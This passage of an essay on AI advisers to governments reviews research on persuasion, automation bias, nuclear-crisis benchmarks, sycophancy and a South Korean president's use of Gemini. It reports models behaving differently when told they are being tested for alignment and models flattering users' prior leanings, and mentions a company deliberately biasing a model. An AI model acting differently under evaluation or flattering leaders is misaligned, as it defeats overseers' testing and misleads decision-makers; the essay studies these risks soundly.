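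The comparison with human persuaders has a similar limit. The debaters and canvassers were typing to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. A chief of staff who has worked with the president for twenty years can speak to her in person, knows what she has overlooked before, and has a reputation to lose. We cannot tell from the experiments whether an AI would be more persuasive than such an adviser.

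*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so none of these numbers can be assumed to hold for a decision about war. The study also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it changed people's minds. A government could therefore not judge an AI adviser's influence just by searching its answers for such tactics.

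The greatest difference between these experiments and advising a president may be that participants normally heard from only one adviser. Presidents often hear their advisers disagree, and a single objection from a well-informed general might undo much of a chatbot's persuasive effect. One objection might not be enough, however, if the chatbot had made many claims. An experiment could test this by giving each participant two advisers who disagreed and could see each other's arguments.

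## Whether the results hold for officials, officers and other experts

A foreign minister may be harder to influence than the volunteers in the persuasion experiments, because she knows more and hears from officials who disagree with one another. She may also have told parliament what she thinks, which would make changing her mind embarrassing.

But she also has a dozen other decisions to make before the evening, and she is most likely to consult an AI about the ones she cannot settle herself. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which of these differences matters more. The best evidence comes from experiments on people who do expert or official work, most of them doctors or soldiers rather than ministers.

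### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025.

The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of the real rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told in the instructions that it came from either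 an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. The recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and all of whom had been to university, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

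The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but there are other possibilities. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent of the answers right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing, so many of the public could not have checked the advice themselves. The difference the researchers attribute to training remained, though, when they allowed for practice scores. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made millions of people familiar with AI mistakes.

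The cadets and the public showed almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. Both figures are probably too high. The paper describes the test as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 cadet rounds, and the cadets should have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524 of the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, since four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI). If the 516 include nearly all of those rounds, the paper has counted cadets who were already right, and had nothing to change, as rejecting good advice.

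Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as wrongly relying on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew did not believe the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries habitually relied on the automated settings. Failures in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen.

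The experiment probably understates how serious automation bias would be with a good AI adviser. The recommendations were wrong about half the time, whereas a model that a government had chosen carefully would be right far more often. The paper cites a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiment also tested only whether people acted on a wrong recommendation, not whether they would overlook an enemy aircraft because the machine gave no warning, which is the kind of error that filtering produces.

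### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

The public's answers came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran with 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

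The results fitted this prediction. People with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience combined) had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The people with the most background may have judged the advice better, or they may just have been surer of themselves. Few of them were real experts, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never learned how it works could easily be near the peak of the curve.

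In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on the AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the military here because fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a president who has to judge why brigades are moving faces a different kind of question, which a clear image can't settle.

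### Civil servants and police officers

Experiments in the Netherlands found little sign that officials trust a machine more than a person. In 2023 the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three studies in which participants assessed teachers. Each saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and was told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and this was also true of the 1,345 civil servants in the third study.

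That result shows only that the word "algorithm" did not give the advice extra weight. The officials may still have given too much weight to bad advice from either source. For example, a president who trusts a chatbot only as much as she trusts her chief of staff may still trust it a great deal.

In the second study, members of the public were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that discriminated against them, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. If this explanation is right, officials can learn to distrust a particular kind of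 advice, at least after a national scandal.

Police officers also accepted advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch officers tried a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference.

By Dahl's measure, an adviser whom people follow only when they already agree has hardly any power. An AI adviser of this kind is unlikely to talk an experienced officer out of a sound judgement. But it also cannot easily correct him when his intuition is wrong, and it may make him more confident in the mistake.

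### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine has produced the best experiments on experts and language models, because researchers can write cases with known answers and insert mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors were offered the model's real recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

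Doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower out of 100 for diagnostic reasoning than the other group. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent. The recommendations contained errors in only half of their cases, so if their work on the other half did not suffer, they lost about 28 points on each case with an error. About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

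This trial compares good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. The doctors were qualified, trained in AI and free to ignore it, and they had about twelve minutes for each patient. These doctors are a closer match for a busy minister than the cadets. However, there were only 44 of them, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

The doctors may have done worse than the cadets because a language model can supply reasons and references with its advice, which may make a wrong answer look well supported. The cadets saw only whether the adviser classified the aircraft as friendly, and could compare this with the picture.

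*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how references affected 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered sixteen questions alone. The doctor then saw the answer of a model that searched medical texts and cited them, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could revise the original response. With the model's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

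In 48 cases a doctor began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The doctor kept his own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where he thought none of the model's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where he thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see convincing citations, so some may have judged a source supportive because the model had already persuaded them. Still, a president who asks her AI adviser for its sources should not take a list of relevant intelligence reports as proof that they support its answer.

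Experts do better when they can see the evidence directly, as pathologists can by looking at a slide again. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined images of lung tissue with help from a model that reads such images. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 predictions they saw, and in 12 cases a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error.

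Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as sources of second medical opinions, reviews a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on the same task on its own. In another study it reviews, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Expertise therefore does not seem to make people consistently more sceptical or more trusting of AI, and the same expert may reject a correct diagnosis and accept a false one.

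### Judges and caseworkers

The largest experiment on public officials gave them an AI tool rather than deliberately wrong advice. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) divided 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts into three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received the general training alone. Training in how to use JudgeGPT made judges more likely to adopt it.

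The training also lowered the proportion of cases in which judges delegated something to the AI that they should have done themselves, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The number of such cases could still rise if judges used the assistant more. For example, if training doubled use and cut the inappropriate share from 10 to 6 per cent, there would be a fifth more inappropriate uses. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, wants technical safeguards as well as training, and thinks judges should be encouraged not to rely on the assistant too much.

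The trial compared kinds of access and training, so it does not show how often a judge would follow a wrong answer about the law. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about delays in the American food assistance programme, mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. A government would also need to know what happens when the chatbots are inaccurate.

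### Knowledge of the issue

One result from the persuasion experiments seems to show directly that knowledgeable people are harder to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about an issue before they discussed it. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

But AI's lead is the difference between its effect and that of human persuaders, so it can shrink either because AI persuades less or because people persuade more. Suppose, with invented figures, that human persuaders move both groups by 6 points. To produce leads of 7.0 and 5.4 points, AI must move the less informed by 13 points and the better informed by 11.4, so knowledge gives some protection against AI. Suppose instead that AI moves both groups by 13 points, while human persuaders move the less informed by 6 and the better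 informed by 7.6. The leads are the same, but knowledge gives no protection against AI. The better informed are easier for people to persuade, perhaps because they can follow a short argument that leaves out the background. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure AI's own effect in each group against a control group.

The same caution applies to people with fixed opinions. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially less favourable to the position and 3.7 among those who were more favourable, though the second group had less room to move. These results give no sign that initial disagreement protects people from AI.

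Even if the whole 1.6-point difference were resistance, it would be small, and it was measured among members of the public who differed in how much they had read about a policy. A minister who has spent years on a subject is well outside that range of knowledge. But her expertise protects her only on that subject, and she may consult the model mostly about others.

### How politicians respond to evidence from people

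Elected leaders do change policies because of outside advice. The economist Jonas Hjort and his colleagues showed this in 2021 with experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and they revised their beliefs after learning the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

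That figure is a direct estimate of Dahl's *M*, about 0.10, for a decision made by real governments. The policy was cheap, simple and likely to bring in money, so the mayors had little reason to resist. The advice also came from human researchers. A language model that gave the same evidence might have less effect because mayors would trust it less, or more effect because it could answer their questions about local tax rules at any hour.

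Officials can also misjudge the evidence they accept. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, development workers and researchers revised their beliefs after seeing the results of programme evaluations. Participants responded more strongly to results better than they expected than to worse ones, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If leaders treat intelligence in the same way, a president might remember only one number from a model's honest estimate that the chance of an attack is between 30 and 80 per cent.

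Political commitments make matters worse. In experiments published in 2019, Martin Baekgaard and his colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence about public services. The politicians tended to misread evidence that conflicted with what they already believed. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this, but the politicians' existing attitudes affected their answers more with more evidence.

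This is an important reason to doubt that the results from the public carry over. If more facts make a committed politician hold her opinion more firmly, the many factual claims that persuaded volunteers could be the wrong way to persuade her. But the Danish politicians were reading evidence rather than talking to anyone. A chatbot can find out what a politician objects to and respond to it, or choose a subject on which she has not yet taken a position.

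A change in opinion may also be a poor guide to what a leader will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Tappin and co-authors (2026) had AI models try to persuade members of the public to sign real petitions and give money to charity, as well as to change their views. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. AI affected both views and actions, but they found no correlation between its effects on the two. Providing information explained the changes in attitudes, but they found no evidence that it explained the changes in behaviour. A model could therefore get a minister to approve something while barely changing her stated opinion, or change her opinion without affecting what she does.

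### An experiment on serving officials

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can persuade serving ministers or legislators. Such an experiment is possible, since researchers recruited politicians for the Brazilian and Danish studies. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* notes that official documents give only a limited picture of how chatbots may influence decisions inside governments.

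A good experiment would give officials realistic cases from their own field, such as whether to impose sanctions after a cyberattack whose origin is disputed. Each official would write down a provisional decision, consult a model and then make a final decision. Researchers would randomly assign each official a model that argued for sanctions or one that argued against them, with accurate evidence in both cases. The difference between the two groups in the share who imposed sanctions would measure the model's power over that decision. In some cases, researchers would plant an error in the model's answer that the official could catch by checking the attached documents, which would measure automation bias separately.

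The study should also have some officials decide alone after reading the model's answer, and others decide after hearing a human specialist disagree with it. If the specialist's objection removed most of the effect, the persuasion results would be weak evidence about a well-run cabinet. Members of the public should work through the same cases, because only a direct comparison can show whether officials are harder to influence or the cases are harder to argue about.

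Such a study would need about 770 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who impose sanctions. All 650 members of Britain's House of Commons would be too few if each decided one case, but 130 officials who each decided six cases would be roughly enough.

Officials responding to invented cases would still not feel the fear of being wrong. A ministry could reduce that problem by copying the Brazilian experiment. It could pick two harmless policies that its experts considered equally good, have its model recommend one at random to each local office, and check a year later what the offices had done. It could not do this with a mobilisation, so evidence about the gravest decisions will have to come from crisis simulations with experienced officials and from records of what real leaders asked their advisers and did next.

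## What current models recommend, and whether they flatter the person asking

Nobody has tested how serving ministers respond to models' advice, though researchers have asked models hundreds of thousands of policy questions. These tests show which way a model's advice leans, but not whether a leader would follow it, because no leader takes part.

Suppose advice to threaten nuclear force makes a president 10 percentage points more likely to do so, which is an *M* of 0.10. If she replaced a model that gives this advice 8 per cent of the time with one that gives it 23 per cent of the time, her chance of making the threat would rise by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points. Researchers can measure the 0.15 by testing models, but they need experiments on people to measure the 10.

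### Advice in nuclear crises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, told eight models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions and gave them 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, such as losing half its nuclear arsenal to an enemy's conventional strikes. The model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear weapons.

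The researchers varied the state named in the scenarios and added sentences to some of them, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. The table shows the results for the crisis scenarios, in per cent.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat or use | Same, advising the US | Same, advising North Korea | All five answers identical |
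|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 20 | 13 | 39 | 25 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 13 | 10 | 33 | 72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 23 | 13 | 55 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 10 | 6 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | 45 | 16 | 12 | 33 | 37 |

Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. It would be misleading to call a model hawkish or dovish in general. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended rejecting arms control agreements 69 per cent of the time. All eight models almost always advised states against building a first nuclear weapon.

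The models' recommendations differed greatly depending on which state they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time to North Korea and 10 per cent of the time to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do rely on early nuclear threats, and some answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Even so, a government with a reputation for nuclear threats may get advice that encourages more of them.

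Adding two sentences, that the state's survival was at risk and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, had a smaller effect. Together they raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations from 16 to 24 per cent, and GPT's and GLM's rates by about 4 points each. They had no clear effect on the other five models.

The models' advice also varied when the same question was repeated. In 24 per cent of the crisis questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A president who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

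The benchmark has no expert answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether any of these rates is too high. The fixed options may also distort the results. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation.

The choice of model can also affect which options a leader considers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never found a peaceful way for the United States to acquire the island, although the game allowed one. An official who consulted only one of those five might not realise that a peaceful option existed.

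### The language of the question

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in a board game. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. In one version, where the country was about to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 per cent of the English games, but in none of the Japanese games.

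Models were not always more cautious in languages other than English. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 per cent of games in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five of the other models recommended a launch at least two-thirds of the time in every language. Each percentage comes from about 30 games, so small differences mean little.

The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent asked in English, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 37 per cent of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent if told to reason in English. The 93 per cent is surprising because the rate was only 40 per cent with no instruction about reasoning. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. The model's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs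 that the question had not raised, but this doesn't show that his explanation is right.

GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of these games, but in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. Models in the game read that their leaders expected to win, and read nothing about civilians or ethics. A government therefore cannot assume that a model's behaviour in one kind of test will carry over to the questions it asks.

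### Models that know they are being tested

A model may also give different advice if its input shows that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each of the 32 scenarios set five factors to high or low: chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

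In half the trials, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating for going to war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without the added sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings with it. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

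The models may have treated the sentence as a request to put human values first, so the result does not show that they were trying to deceive anyone. But a ministry that told a model it was being tested for safety might approve an adviser whose everyday advice was more warlike than its test answers. The ministry would learn more from test questions that looked like ordinary work.

### Comparisons with human players

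Early tests suggested that models were more aggressive than people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and the models' responses changed with details of the scenario.

Newer models are harder to characterise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with graduate students in four exercises on topics such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choices among three to six options would produce.

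Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a leader who skimmed the explanation could miss how forceful the recommendation was. Because the human players were students, the study cannot show whether current models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise.

The role a model is given also affects what it chooses. In a 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne, recent models led opposing states in a nuclear crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

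Simple changes can make a model escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a test in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Lowering its temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) from 1 to 0.01 cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. In a separate test, telling it to write down ways of reducing tension before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions.

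Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is encouraging but limited to ten games per setting with one weak model. A lower score is also not always better, because a country about to be attacked may need to mobilise.

### Romanian bills

A more ordinary use of AI is to explain what a bill is for. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asked for the most likely official reasons for each. A separate language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the published reasons.

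Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. The models did best on bills that made procedural changes or put European Union directives into national law, which tend to follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on bills with unusual political motives, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution. For these bills, the models gave plausible reasons that the official document did not support.

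Claude Haiku often identified the right kind of argument but cited invented article numbers or wrong dates. A busy legislator might trust such an answer because its structure and vocabulary look expert. The scores may be too high, since the judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers. They also measure agreement with the government's stated reasons, which may not be its real ones.

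### A hundred advisers and a hundred copies

Suppose 100 ministries each ask a different adviser how likely a rival is to attack. Some advisers overestimate the danger and others underestimate it, typically by about 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average estimate will typically be wrong by only about 1 point. If the ministries instead consult 100 copies of one model that overstates the danger by 10 points, the average will be 10 points too high, and consulting more copies won't reduce the error.

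Different models may share some of their errors. If each adviser's typical error is σ, the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, and there are *n* advisers, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With σ = 10, *n* = 100 and ρ = 0.4, that is about 6.4 points.

Nobody has measured ρ for advice to governments. Agreement among Solopova and colleagues' six models was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was 0.39 when the students were included. The models were therefore only slightly more like one another than like the students, and some of their agreement may have been on good choices. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave clearly different patterns of answers, but no pair did on whether to build nuclear weapons. A second company's model may therefore add a different view on one question and almost nothing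 on another.

Copies of one model can answer the same question differently, but they still share the model's leaning. If 100 governments each put one of the benchmark's crisis questions to GLM, about 23 would get a nuclear recommendation, compared with about 8 if they used ERNIE. Lowering the temperature to reduce this randomness would make each government's advice more consistent, but it would also make it more similar to the advice other governments get from the same model.

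Rival states may also consult the same model. If it overstated the danger of attack to both presidents, both might mobilise. A leaning towards caution could likewise restrain both sides.

A small bias in a widely used model can therefore have a lot of influence. If it changed one decision in a hundred, individual ministries probably would not notice, but across 10,000 decisions it would change 100, all in the same direction. A company might create such a bias deliberately.

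### Flattery and first opinions

Sycophancy works against this uniformity, because a model that agrees with whoever is asking will tell different leaders different things. But leaders who hear their own assumptions repeated, as Yarhi-Milo warned they might, lose a chance to find out that they are wrong. Presidents may be especially vulnerable, because they have often reached office by backing their own judgement and may suspect that colleagues who disagree are disloyal.

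Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effect of sycophancy on about 1,500 Americans. Each person made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning on each decision. For only some of them, they then talked to an AI model for about three minutes before deciding.

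The ordinary version of the AI was sycophantic, since about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's first leaning. Yet it usually moderated people's choices. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking with the AI reduced that gap by about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 kinds of decision, though the change was clear in only ten. Of the 249 researchers in the field whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected AI to push people further apart.

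The likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions some things the person had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary AI. A more flattering version was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77 per cent of the considerations it raised supported their side. This version had almost no effect on the gap, so the extra flattery cancelled most of the moderating effect.

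This is good evidence that sycophantic models don't always harden opinions. But most participants had formed their opinion minutes earlier and had only a few dollars at stake, whereas a president may have defended hers for years. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues. They also cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which a flattering AI left people less willing to repair a personal quarrel than an AI that challenged them did. That result may be more relevant to a leader in a dispute with a neighbouring country.

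Flattery reduces a model's power to redirect a leader. If the model always supports what the president already favours, nobody can use it to move her from mobilisation to talks. Its agreement can still strengthen her resolve. If it raised her chance of mobilising from 60 to 90 per cent, *M* would be 0.30, but only in the direction she already favoured.

Her decisions can still get worse. Suppose her first leaning would be wrong in 30 of 100 crises. An honest adviser talks her out of 15 of those mistakes and into 5 new ones, leaving 20, while a flatterer leaves all 30. Flattery could also be worse than having no AI. If her generals would have corrected 10 of the 30 mistakes, but the model's agreement made her too confident to consult them, she would make 10 more mistakes than she would have without the model.

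In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more flattering AI raised people's certainty more than the ordinary version did, but apparently improved their accuracy less. The share of supporting arguments predicted the AI's effect on decisions better than the amount of praise did. A ministry checking its own model for sycophancy should therefore count the arguments on each side, not just the compliments. It could also have an aide ask the model the question without revealing the president's view.

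## How leaders and governments use AI advice

The best-documented case of a head of government consulting a chatbot is South Korean President Lee Jae Myung's, because he published the answer himself. His opponents then asked the same model their own questions, got answers they preferred, and accused him of asking a leading question.

### President Lee and Gemini

The dispute was about who may attend cabinet meetings. On 2 October 2026 South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Public Prosecution Office. President Lee wanted the head of each to attend. Critics objected that these agencies might one day have to investigate the president, his party or his ministers. The objection was more pointed because Lee's own trials on corruption allegations had stopped when he took office.

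Cabinet attendance also broke with custom. No prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs had attended only three times, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo.

Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended the cabinet meeting on Tuesday 20 October. The next day President Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer relied on the Government Organization Act, which puts the agencies under the president's authority. *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026) quotes a line from Gemini's answer that dismisses the case for excluding the two chiefs as sophistry. *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) prints the same line as Lee's own words. When a president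 posts a chatbot's sentence, readers may not know or care which of them wrote it.

*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that by Friday at least five of Lee's opponents had quoted Gemini answers of their own. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the main opposition party, asked Gemini whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that it could. A colleague told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. The party's leader asked Gemini about Lee's trials and reported the answer as "Of course they should resume". Another opposition politician suggested replacing the president with Gemini.

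These answers conflict less than the politicians implied. Lee's answer was about what the law allows, while Kim Jae-won's was about how attendance would look. A practice can be legal and still damage trust in investigators, so both could be right. When the Chosun Ilbo asked whether the arrangement was proper, it got something closer to a contradiction, an answer that the chiefs were in principle not among those who attend. But as Han points out, a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so each question would have to be asked many times to find out how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

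### A changed belief or borrowed authority

The dates suggest that Lee used Gemini to lend authority to a view he already held. He had been calling since January for the heads of investigative agencies to attend. *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* (박, 2026) reports his office's reply that he already believed the argument and had made it publicly at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post. Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were ignoring basic facts. In April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini sometimes failed to answer the question.

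Lee may have consulted Gemini privately last winter, before he settled on the policy, but nothing in the reports suggests it. So the case is poor evidence that chatbots change presidents' minds.

Lee's use of Gemini isn't strong evidence that borrowed authority works either. Anyone could question the same chatbot, and within two days his opponents had used it against him. Civic groups close to his party also criticised the arrangement, arguing that a legal power to supervise the agencies did not justify seating their chiefs in cabinet meetings. On 22 October his office promised that cabinet meetings would not discuss individual investigations or indictments, according to 서울신문's *靑, 중수청장 국무회의 참석 논란에 “공소 지휘 내용 일체 다루지 않을 것* (2026). That promise addressed the critics' main worry much better than the Gemini answer had. A president who quoted a classified government system would be harder to challenge,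 because opponents could not question it themselves.

A journalist covering the dispute asked Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control. She answered that there is no simple way to watch for good use, and that the more important a person's decisions are, the more it matters that they are "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". In Seoul that network included newspapers, civic groups and a parliamentary audit. It reacted within days because Lee had shown everyone the answer, and it could not have reacted if he had kept his question to himself.

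Bryson also separates the rules for using generative AI well from the rules for making sensitive decisions well, and thinks a leader who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow both sets. She rarely uses generative AI for her own academic work. When she does and the answer isn't obvious, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. She adds that leaders have to think about espionage, which is sensible, since a president's questions would reveal a good deal about the president's plans.

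### What other leaders and commanders have disclosed

Donald Trump has told the public much less than Lee has. Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026) describes a flight home from Ireland on 13 September 2026, when reporters asked him about his own use of AI. He confirmed that he used it but would not say how. Less than three weeks later, *Time* published its account of his long session with Grok. That account depends on an unnamed official who was in the room, and Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that it included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI.

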